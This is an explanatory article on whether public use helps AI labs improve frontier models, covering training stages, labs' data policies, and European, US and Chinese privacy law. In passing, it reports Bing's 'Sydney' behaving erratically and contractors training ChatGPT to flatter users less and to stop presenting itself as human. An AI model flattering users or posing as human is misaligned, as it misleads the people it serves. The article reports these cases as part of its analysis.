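# Does public deployment help AI labs build stronger models, apart from the revenue it brings?

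## What does a lab get from public use besides money?

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When a lab releases a model, as a chat application or as a service that other firms build on, customers pay for it, and their money helps buy the computing power for the next one. The lab also learns from how people use the model, including what they ask for, which answers they like and where the model goes wrong. Deployment feedback is everything a lab learns from the use of its released models.

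Forecasts of AI depend partly on how much labs need public use. If the strongest models improve only through use, then hospitals and law firms that take ten years to adopt AI hold back the technology as well as their own work. If labs can improve their models without public use, those models may become far more capable than the ones the economy has put to work.

### How labs make a frontier model

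A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives passages with the last word missing, as Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right word more probable next time. Pretraining takes an enormous amount of text. Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), Dwarkesh Patel says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026).

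After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer requests. Labs train it further in three ways, together called post-training. In the first, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. In the second, people compare pairs of answers, and the lab trains another model to predict which answer they would prefer, then uses that prediction as a score. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as programming problems. The model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic test scores each one, and the lab changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

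User data can enter at any of these points. Conversations can serve as text to predict or examples to imitate, ratings can serve as preferences, and the jobs users bring can become scored tasks. But someone at the lab has to add this data to training. Telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, as an example in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* shows.

### One faulty formula, six channels

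Suppose a user asks a model for the total March sales in a spreadsheet of orders. The model writes a formula that adds up the orders dated 1 March through 31 March, but the total is too low. The sheet stores a time with each date, and the spreadsheet program treats "31 March" as midnight at the start of that day, so the formula leaves out nearly all of that day's orders. The user reports the problem, and the model writes a new formula that includes everything up to the start of 1 April.

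| Channel | What this case gives the lab | Where it can go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the conversation | The request, the faulty formula, the complaint, the working formula | Pretraining text or a post-training example |
| Explicit feedback | A thumbs-down on the first answer, if the user bothers to click | Preference training |
| Implicit feedback | The correction in the next message; the second formula left in place | Preference training or a reward signal |
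| Failure reports | A complaint from the user's employer that monthly totals run low | A new test or a new scored task |
| Usage statistics | One more conversation about spreadsheets, one more that needed a correction | Decisions about which data to buy or build |
| Pull of products on research | Accountants cancelling, and a sales team that wants to know why | The choice of research projects |

The channels give the lab quite different information. The text of the conversation shows exactly what was wrong with the formula, while a count of spreadsheet conversations shows only that people care about spreadsheets. Implicit feedback depends on where the model runs. Inside the spreadsheet program, the lab may see that the user kept the formula, but in a chat window it sees only the user's next message. If the user had not checked the total, they might have thanked the model for the same faulty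 formula.

Failure reports can reveal problems that nobody at the lab thought to test for. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor give two examples in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures.

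Observers disagree about how strongly products influence labs' research. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan published in April 2025, Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, described labs as building the minimum that keeps investors interested while they pursue far more general systems. Narayanan thought labs had been forced, perhaps reluctantly, into much more product work than they had hoped to do.

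### What the feedback might improve

If the lab trains on the March correction and thousands like it, one possible gain is a better fit to the product. The model would put the formula first, keep the explanation short, and use semicolons where the user's version of the program requires them. Customers notice these changes, but they don't make the model more capable.

Another benefit is reliability. The model in the example could already write the right formula, since it did so after the user complained. If it goes from getting such requests right 80% of the time to 99%, it becomes far more useful without learning to do anything new.

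Frontier capability means the hardest tasks that the strongest existing models can do, such as rebuilding a company's accounts from raw ledgers over several days without help. It is much less clear that users' corrections to date ranges improve this capability.

It is not settled, though, where reliability ends and capability begins. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which systems can do a task but not dependably enough to be left alone with it. Cotra replied to Narayanan that the gap may come from one or two missing capabilities, above all noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. A model with those capabilities would check its own March total, and the lab would not need to collect millions of date errors.

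### The replacement test

A lab can use a kind of data without needing it. The replacement test measures that need by how much more slowly the lab's strongest models would improve if it kept its revenue but lost the data, given the substitutes it could buy or build.

If the lab lost every spreadsheet correction that its users make, it would still have money to pay accountants to write requests and check the answers. It could also write a program that generates ten thousand order sheets, some with times of day and some without, calculates the right total for each, and scores the model's answers. Such a program grades more exactly than a customer does. The lab's own finance staff also use the model and may run into the same problem with midnight. The lab may well have trained on the customer's correction, which cost it next to nothing, but it needs that correction only for what these substitutes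 fail to supply.

They might not supply the idea, however. The program generates sheets with times of day only if somebody has thought to include them. One user complaint is enough to prompt that, and the ten-thousandth adds very little, so users can be very valuable for discovering problems even if their data in bulk has little value.

A lab that trains on no customer conversations may still depend on customers if it decided to hire accountants because of usage statistics. Each channel therefore has to be assessed separately, and a substitute fully replaces public use only if the lab could have chosen it without observing users.

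### The published positions

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on a loop between building products and seeing people use them. In their main example, self-driving cars, better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the technology. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, went through a similar loop in a few hours by playing chess against itself. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so the loop has to run again in each sector and sometimes in each firm, and that privacy restricts what firms will share with AI companies. In the 2025 essay, however, their argument is mostly about applications, and they write that it holds even if progress in AI methods could be sped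 up without limit.

Narayanan makes the claim more strongly elsewhere. He told Cotra that "much of the learning has to happen through deployment", and he wrote in slides for the World Bank that learning from the internet is over and AI must now learn by doing. In November 2025, both camps in the dispute signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody will develop "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything people can) in the lab. They say it will require a feedback loop with the real world, which will limit the pace of development.

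In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release, a huge bottleneck. In his 2026 essay on learning on the job, he complains that labs throw away their most valuable data, because only deployment reveals what happens inside the organisations that use a model and what mistakes it tends to make there. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power goes into running models for users and does almost nothing to improve them. This implies that labs now advance largely without this data, and Patel writes that learning from deployment would be very different from how AI improves today. He expects models to start learning this way by about the end of 2027, when a user might approve a week of joint work and the model would absorb what it had learned.

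Patel also describes the opposing view. Labs hope that training on millions of checkable tasks, across thousands of simulated workplaces, will produce a general problem-solver. Such a model might not need to update its weights on the job if six months of experience could fit into the text it can process at once. Patel is doubtful because nobody can replay a court case or an election campaign a thousand times inside a data centre.

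*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of AI progress without public use. In January 2027, a fictional lab named OpenBrain decides not to release its model Agent-2. It trains Agent-2 on synthetic data (training data that models write) and on recordings that people make of themselves doing long tasks, for which it pays billions of dollars. It also uses almost continuous reinforcement learning on games, coding and research problems. The weights change every day, much as Patel would like, but the new data comes from the previous day's version. OpenBrain also keeps a stronger successor in-house, and in July it releases a cheaper and weaker version to the public. Customers bring OpenBrain $35 billion in 2026, but they are not among the listed sources of Agent-2's training data. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways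 From AI 2027* that companies in the middle of such an acceleration would probably release few models, since they would rather spend the resources on going faster.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the same team at the AI Futures Project, answers Narayanan and Kapoor directly. The team argues that self-driving cars took decades because today's systems learn inefficiently from data, whereas teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. They see no reason why this inefficiency should persist. They add that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and ask how efficient a model must become to extract something useful from them. If there are 300 million conversations a day, averaging a thousand tokens each (the length is a guess), fifty days would produce as much text as Llama 3 was trained on. Unlike the argument in the scenario, this one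 allows that real-world data may matter, but holds that labs may already have plenty.

Cotra thought the disagreement was about transfer, meaning how well skills learned where data is plentiful carry over to work where data is scarce. She suggested that ten million rounds of video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. Narayanan accepted this test, agreeing that strong generalisation from games to open-ended work, or a truly convincing simulation, would count against his speed limit. He said the most persuasive evidence would be a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding, that had been developed mostly inside the lab.

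Both sides have since shifted, though not clearly on this point. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and see human and organisational change as the main bottleneck. None of the four theses summarising their view makes capability depend on deployment. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but see a widening gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. On the other side, by November 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033, citing events and a better forecasting model. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, lists a bottleneck in continuous learning among the things that could delay AI. Lifland, on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), still defended the scenario as a detailed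 hypothesis worth working through, even if unlikely to come true as written.

### The data flywheel

If deployment does improve models, a lab's lead might be self-reinforcing. In this "data flywheel", users provide data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users, though each step depends on certain conditions. Patel predicts something similar in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). He argues that once deployment becomes part of training, the lab with the best model will attract more use on more complicated work, and the feedback will improve its model further.

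Users provide usable training data only if they, or their employers, let the lab train on it. Their work must also be hard enough to challenge a strong model, and the lab must be able to tell from the record whether the model succeeded. Patel expects labs to seek permission by subsidising customers who share their sessions, and perhaps by refusing their best models to companies that won't.

Usage data improves a model only if the lab can learn from it. Changing a model's weights takes so many examples that live products have so far learned one shared thing from all their users. For example, the Tab model in Cursor, a code editor, learns which suggested edits programmers accept from more than 400 million requests a day. Data from a single firm is much scarcer, and merging what a model learns there into the model everyone uses may be even harder. The model must also keep learning new things.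 In a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants each learning a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps seeing nothing important that the others had missed.

A better model brings more users only if they notice the difference and can switch. At present they can switch, and Patel points out that a programmer may start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Switching would be harder if a model had adapted to a firm's habits over months. That would protect the leading lab, but it would also weaken the link between model quality and number of users, because customers would stay even when a rival had the better model.

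For public use to give a lab a lead, the loop must also improve its models faster than rivals can improve theirs by other means. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it only in June. If models learned mainly from deployment, those four months would give an advantage to any competitor that released a weaker model sooner. Revenue creates a similar loop, because users' payments buy computing power, which makes a better model. If a lab's lead grew along with its user base, either loop could be the cause.

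## Which user conversations do labs train on?

Labs need permission to train on users' conversations, and the default depends on which of two kinds of contract applies. Consumer terms cover people who sign up for a chatbot themselves, whether or not they pay. Commercial terms cover organisations that buy accounts for their staff, and developers who connect their own software to a model through an API (a way for one program to send requests to another). Labs usually train on conversations under consumer terms unless the user refuses, but under commercial terms they usually promise not to unless the customer agrees.

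*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, reviews 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, though for Amazon the only evidence was a notice inside the chatbot. The paper describes a two-tiered system in which business customers' data is typically exempt by default, while consumers have to opt out, if they can.

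### The rules in late 2026

The companies make different claims about how much these conversations help their models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users that training on their content makes the company's models better at their specific problems and improves general capabilities. xAI (2025), which makes the Grok chatbot, likewise says that chats help improve its models' capabilities and safety. Meta claims less on its page about training data, which credits users' interactions with the continuous improvement of AI features, but credits public and licensed data with "the breadth and quality needed for general intelligence". None of the three companies gives a measurement to support its claims. OpenAI and xAI also make theirs on pages that explain how to opt out of training, where they have a reason to make sharing sound worthwhile.

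The rules below come mainly from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the xAI and Meta pages, and the privacy policy of the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026).

| Developer | Consumer chats | How to refuse | How long the company keeps chats | Business accounts and API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Used by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Not used by default; customers can opt in |
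| Anthropic | Used if the user's setting allows it | Turn the setting off, or use an incognito chat | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Not used unless the customer opts in |
| Google | Used while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn it off, or use a temporary chat | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; three years for chats that staff have reviewed | Business accounts: not used outside the customer's organisation without permission. The consumer notice does not cover the API |
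| Meta | Used | Objection form in the EU; no general switch stated | No fixed period stated | Chats with businesses that use Meta's AI can help improve its products |
| xAI | May be used | Turn off "Improve the model", or use Private Chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Not used |
| DeepSeek | Used | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | As long as the account exists | The consumer policy does not cover apps that others build on its API |

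DeepSeek describes its switch in its terms of use, which the blogger cncsmonster quotes in *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*. The company also states there that it uses conversations "to a minimal extent" and only after removing identifying details. Meta's form dates from April 2025, when the company announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would start training on Europeans' chats with its assistant. Outside Europe, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), only Brazilians could opt out, although anyone could keep a chat out of future training by deleting it.

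Opting out of training doesn't always exclude a user's conversations. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Whatever the user's setting, OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, one of its programmes for more sensitive work, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. When a user sends feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats with it, and turning off Keep Activity doesn't stop Google from making anonymised data out of chats. In some regions, people who use Grok without logging in cannot opt out.

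### Anthropic's change of terms

Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default, which Heise's *Opt-out required* (2025) describes as a difference from Anthropic's competitors. But it did train on some chats from users who had opted in. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's documentation for Claude 4, which lists opted-in users' data alongside web pages, contractors' work and data that Anthropic generated itself.

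Anthropic's new terms, announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), required everyone on the Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether the company could train on their conversations. The choice also covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when people use it from those accounts. Anthropic first set a deadline of 28 September, then moved it to 8 October. After that, anyone who had not chosen had to do so before using Claude again. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the revised policy lets Anthropic train on conversations unless the user disables the setting.

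For users who allow training, Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years. The new terms apply only to new or resumed chats, and Anthropic leaves out any chat that the user deletes before training begins. According to Heise, the company explained the long period by saying that models released now began development 18 to 24 months ago. Five years therefore covers two or three generations of models, and a debugging session from October 2025 could still be in the training data in 2030.

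Anthropic said the data would help future models with "coding, analysis, and reasoning" and improve its detection of harmful content. It presumably expected some benefit, since it gave up a selling point to get the data. But collecting conversations that users are already having costs very little, so even a small expected gain would have justified the change. Anthropic did not extend the new terms to Claude for Work, its government and education services, or the API, where training on customers' data could have lost it contracts.

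### Evidence of what labs actually do

Most of these policies describe what a company may do, and there is less evidence of what it has done. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of each model's training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must disclose whether the developer trained the model on data from users' interactions with its products.

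OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that OpenAI trained the model on user interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The data included text, images, audio and video. OpenAI ticked "no" for interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself, presumably because the model was not yet on the market. It also used synthetic data from earlier GPT models and hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work.

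The summary gives the total amount of text, more than 10 trillion tokens, but not how much of it was user data, so conversations could have been a tenth of the total or a thousandth. It also does not show which stage of training used them. The latest training data dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before OpenAI released the model in Europe, but OpenAI does not say whether any of the conversations are that recent.

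Other developers' summaries are often no more precise. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, graded 38 of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, so the public evidence on DeepSeek is mainly the company's own policy.

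### Users bring the tasks, contractors judge the answers

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article in the technology publication 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Leaked documents showed that they were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

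Google describes a similar process in its privacy notice. Its reviewers judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models' responses. King and colleagues report that contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifiable information.

In this arrangement, users supply the tasks and paid contractors judge the answers. If the user with the March spreadsheet had thanked the model for its faulty formula, a careful contractor could still have caught the error and written the correct formula.

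For this kind of training, the lab already pays for the judgement, so the replacement test applies only to the prompts, and the lab needs relatively few of those. If 500 contractors each reviewed 50 conversations a day (both numbers are guesses), they would cover 25,000, or one in 12,000 of 300 million daily conversations. A lab with a hundredth of that traffic would still have 120 times as many conversations as the same number of reviewers could read. A larger user base would help mainly by supplying rare requests, if the lab could pick them out.

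Cox calls this review an important and overlooked part of how models improve. That may well be true of improvements in ChatGPT's behaviour, such as less flattery and less pretence of being human, but these are not evidence that the same work makes the strongest models capable of harder tasks.

### The work that commercial terms keep out

Anthropic can train on the conversation about the March spreadsheet if the user is a freelancer with a Claude Pro account whose settings allow it. It has promised not to if an accountant does the same job through an employer's Claude for Work account. The promise also covers a law firm reviewing contracts under commercial terms, or a software company running Claude on its private code through the API. These customers bring long, difficult jobs and employ people who can tell whether the result is right. Labs' promises therefore exclude much of the most demanding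 professional work from training.

By default, a lab cannot train its next model on what businesses show it, which weakens the case that labs already learn from deployment in the way Narayanan and Patel have in mind. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra under such a restriction, so it evidently did not need most business customers' conversations to produce a frontier model. Nobody outside the company can say how much better the model would have been with them.

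Labs can keep user data without training on it. Anthropic normally keeps commercial users' Claude Code data for 30 days, though some enterprise customers can arrange for it to keep none. Wirebyte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 requires data retention for safety* reports that the company required 30 days' retention for its Fable 5 model, even from enterprise customers, but for safety purposes.

Labs do train on some professional work, because organisations can volunteer it. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a Development Partner Program, through which an organisation's administrator can agree to share Claude Code sessions for training. It is open only to customers who use Anthropic's own API, not to those who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. OpenAI also lets API customers opt in, for example by giving feedback in its Playground, a page for trying out models. These programmes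 are an early form of the data sharing that Patel expects labs to subsidise.

Labs can also use feedback without training models on it. Claude Code sometimes asks users to rate a session, then asks separately whether Anthropic may look at the transcript. If they agree, Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months and may use it to improve the product, but not to train its models. An engineer could still use such a transcript to find and fix a fault.

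Personal accounts are probably a larger source of difficult work. Consumer terms cover a consultant who pays for ChatGPT Pro, a researcher with a Claude Max plan, and an employee who pastes a client's contract into a private account, whether or not the employer approves. Data from programming tools is richer, since a coding session can record failed attempts, test results and the programmer's corrections. A separate Codex setting lets OpenAI train on the wider environment around a task. A code repository with its own tests is close to what a lab needs for a task that a program can score.

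There seems to be no public figure for how many users opt out of training. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even if nine in ten opted out, OpenAI could still train on conversations from 90 million. Who opts out may matter more than how many do. People with confidential contracts or unpublished research have the most reason to opt out, and if they do so more often than others, labs lose some of their hardest conversations even under consumer terms.

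## How far does privacy law limit training on user data?

Contracts and privacy settings already keep many conversations out of training, and privacy law restricts what labs may do with the rest. So far, the law has mostly changed how labs collect and clean user data, and has only occasionally stopped them from using it.

### Legitimate interest in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. This includes most chatbot conversations, since they are linked to an account and often mention other people. A company needs a legal ground to use such data. Consent is one, but labs mostly rely on "legitimate interest", which lets them use the data without asking users first.

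The main guidance on how this ground applies to AI is *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy authorities. The EDPB adopted the opinion after the Irish authority sent it questions. A company must first have a lawful interest that is real, not speculative, and must state it precisely. Developing a chatbot that assists users can qualify.

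The company must then show that it needs the data, a requirement close to the replacement test. The data has to serve the company's purpose, and there must be no less intrusive method available that would serve it equally well. The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if a model built without it would serve the purpose. It also cites the view of an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice that data must be more than merely useful to the company. A lab with good substitutes for its users' conversations therefore has a weaker legal claim to them, at least in principle. This gives labs a reason to describe user data as essential even when it isn't.

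Finally, the authority weighs the company's interest against the rights of the people concerned. It considers how revealing the data is, how much the company collects, and whether people could reasonably expect this use. Mentioning the use in a privacy policy is not enough to show that they could. The EDPB also distinguishes between using data to adapt a chatbot to one user and using the same data to change the model for everybody. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify data use on that company's scale, particularly where the user is a child.

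Suppose the spreadsheet of March orders lists customers by name. Those customers never signed up with the lab and would not expect to appear in its training data. But the lab doesn't need their names to teach a model about dates, so it can replace the names and keep the formula, which makes the training much easier to justify under privacy law.

The GDPR gives stronger protection to data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. It prohibits using such data outside a few narrow exceptions, which include explicit consent but not legitimate interest. A training switch that is on by default hardly counts as explicit consent. People also mention their own or a relative's symptoms to chatbots in conversations about other things, so a lab has to find this material and filter it out.

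### Objecting, and erasing what a model has learned

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to a company's use of their data, but they must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. The switches in ChatGPT and Claude go further, because users can turn training off without giving a reason. The EDPB lists this kind of unconditional opt-out among the safeguards that can tip the balance between a company's interests and people's rights in the company's favour. An opt-out therefore reduces the data a lab can train on but strengthens its legal case for using the rest.

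People can also ask a company to erase their data, which is simple while a conversation sits in a database. After training, the model contains no record to delete. At each step, the training program adjusts all the weights slightly:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on this batch

The gradient is the direction in which the error grows, and it depends on the weights before the update. Every later step starts from weights that the conversation has already altered, so subtracting the conversation's original contribution would not produce the model that would have existed without it. To get that model, the lab would have to repeat the training without the conversation, starting from the step that used it.

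A cheaper method is to attempt "unlearning", which usually means further training to suppress a particular text. Another is to block the text in the model's output. Neither guarantees that the information is gone. The EDPB warns that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and it accepts a model as anonymous only if the chance of getting anyone's data out, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data.

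The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter for pretraining, but it would seriously hinder a lab that wanted to update its model every day on the previous day's use.

A lab that trains a model unlawfully doesn't automatically lose it. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it and that the earlier breach should not affect its use. If the model still contains personal data, authorities decide case by case whether the breach affects its use. Another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the training data.

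### The OpenAI and Meta cases

On 2 November 2024 Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a media campaign about AI training. The investigation began with a ChatGPT bug on 20 March 2023, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), and the authority also came to object to OpenAI's legal basis for training. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

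The court overturned OpenAI's fine on jurisdictional grounds. PPC Land reports that the court never examined whether the company had complied with the GDPR, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had a valid legal ground for training ChatGPT. Other labs therefore can't rely on the ruling to show that their own training is lawful.

A German court came closer to ruling on whether privacy law allows training on user data. Meta had announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts and on their exchanges with its AI assistant, known in the litigation as "flywheel data". The consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction, which the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

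According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the judges held that Meta did not need separate consent. They saw no equally effective but less intrusive way for Meta to reach its goal, since training requires large amounts of data that cannot be fully anonymised. They also took into account that Meta had told users about its plans the year before and that users could object.

The Cologne court ruled in an urgent procedure, and although its ruling is final, the parties can still bring full proceedings. The judges did not compare models trained with and without Meta's data. Their finding on necessity is about training's need for data in general, so it is weak evidence that data from Meta's users improves its models. The consumer centre's application also concerned data that people had published. European courts do not seem to have ruled yet on whether a lab may train on private chats with its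 assistant.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would add an article to the GDPR naming AI development as a possible legitimate interest. The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text of April 2026 dropped the new article. But on 21 October the Council agreed on a position that includes it.

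The article is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin. Earlier in October, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, wrote that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

The Council's text would let companies develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, but people would have a right to object in every case. Sensitive data could appear in training sets only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that developers often rely on legitimate interest already, so the new article would mainly remove legal doubt.

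The privacy group noyb expects far more to change. Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights, even for decades-old data about people who were never their customers. It adds that the safeguards added by the Council already apply. Cornelißen reads the text differently, because the balancing test is part of the legitimate interest ground and would remain. If noyb is right, the change would help companies with large old archives, such as Google and Meta, much more than labs whose data comes mainly from chatbots.

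Regulators worry about harm that is hard to undo. The EDPB points out that people can hardly foresee what a model might do with their data, that attackers may extract it, and that mass collection may lead people to censor themselves. Developers want certainty before they spend heavily on training, but under the present rules a lab may learn only years later whether an authority agrees with how it balanced its interests against people's rights. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird make a milder complaint in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. They write that organisations welcomed the confirmation that legitimate interest can be a legal basis but had hoped for more practical solutions. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both the AI article and the exception for incidental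 sensitive data.

Both arguments draw on the difficulty of removing data from a trained model. This gives regulators good reason to be strict about what data is used for training, and labs good reason to want clear rules beforehand, since they might have to retrain a model to remove data.

### The United States: promises, deletion orders and lawsuits

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals and insurers, but generally not to a chatbot company whose users describe their own symptoms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, so a lab's legal position depends heavily on what it has promised.

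In January 2024 the FTC warned that it could act against AI companies that broke their promises to business customers about data. In February it warned that companies could be acting unfairly or deceptively if they quietly rewrote a privacy policy to allow AI training on data they already held. Anthropic largely avoided that second problem in 2025 by asking users first and leaving dormant chats out of training.

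The FTC can also make a company delete models and algorithms it developed with user data. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition models and algorithms developed with users' pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW International to delete algorithms developed with children's data from its Kurbo diet app. Losing a model would hurt a frontier lab far more than a fine. No frontier lab seems to have received such an order, but the possibility gives labs a strong reason to record what each user agreed to.

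State laws fill some of the gap. California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents require companies to delete their data and stop selling it, but it doesn't give them a general right to stop a company from training on data it collected itself.

American courts have also forced OpenAI to keep conversations. In the copyright suit brought by The New York Times and others, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Neither order permits OpenAI to train on any additional data. The orders may reduce its training data if users become more careful about what they type after learning that a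 newspaper's lawyers can obtain deleted chats.

### China's consent rule

In China, Article 7 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires providers to get people's consent before training on their personal information, unless a legal exception applies. China's general privacy statute has no broad exception like legitimate interest. Article 11 of the measures also forbids providers from collecting personal information they don't need and from unlawfully keeping user inputs that could identify someone.

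In practice the rule may work much like an opt-out. Under official security requirements from February 2024, providers must keep a record of users' authorisation and let users turn training off within four clicks of the main screen. DeepSeek, for example, has a switch for turning training off.

### Removing the person and keeping the lesson

The simplest technical remedy is to replace identifying details, such as names and email addresses, with invented ones. The EDPB suggests this and considers it especially suitable for language models, where the real details often don't matter. For example, a model can learn as much about handling dates and times, such as midnight on 31 March, from a spreadsheet of invented customers as from one of real customers.

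Removing names from medical records may not make them anonymous, because a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job can together identify a patient. But a doctor may need to know the job to make the diagnosis, so the record is less useful for training if the AI lab removes it. The record may still be personal data if the job stays in.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Imagine that a lab trains a model twice, once on a set of conversations D and once on D′, which lacks one of them. Training is differentially private if the two runs have nearly the same chance of producing any given result. For every set S of possible models,

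P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε limits how much one conversation can matter, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 2, including the conversation can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ.

To achieve this, the training program works out how each conversation would change the weights, caps the size of that change, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. The noise hides what any one conversation contributed, but patterns shared by thousands of conversations remain detectable. In larger batches, the noise is smaller relative to those patterns, so a lab with many users loses less model quality for the same privacy guarantee.

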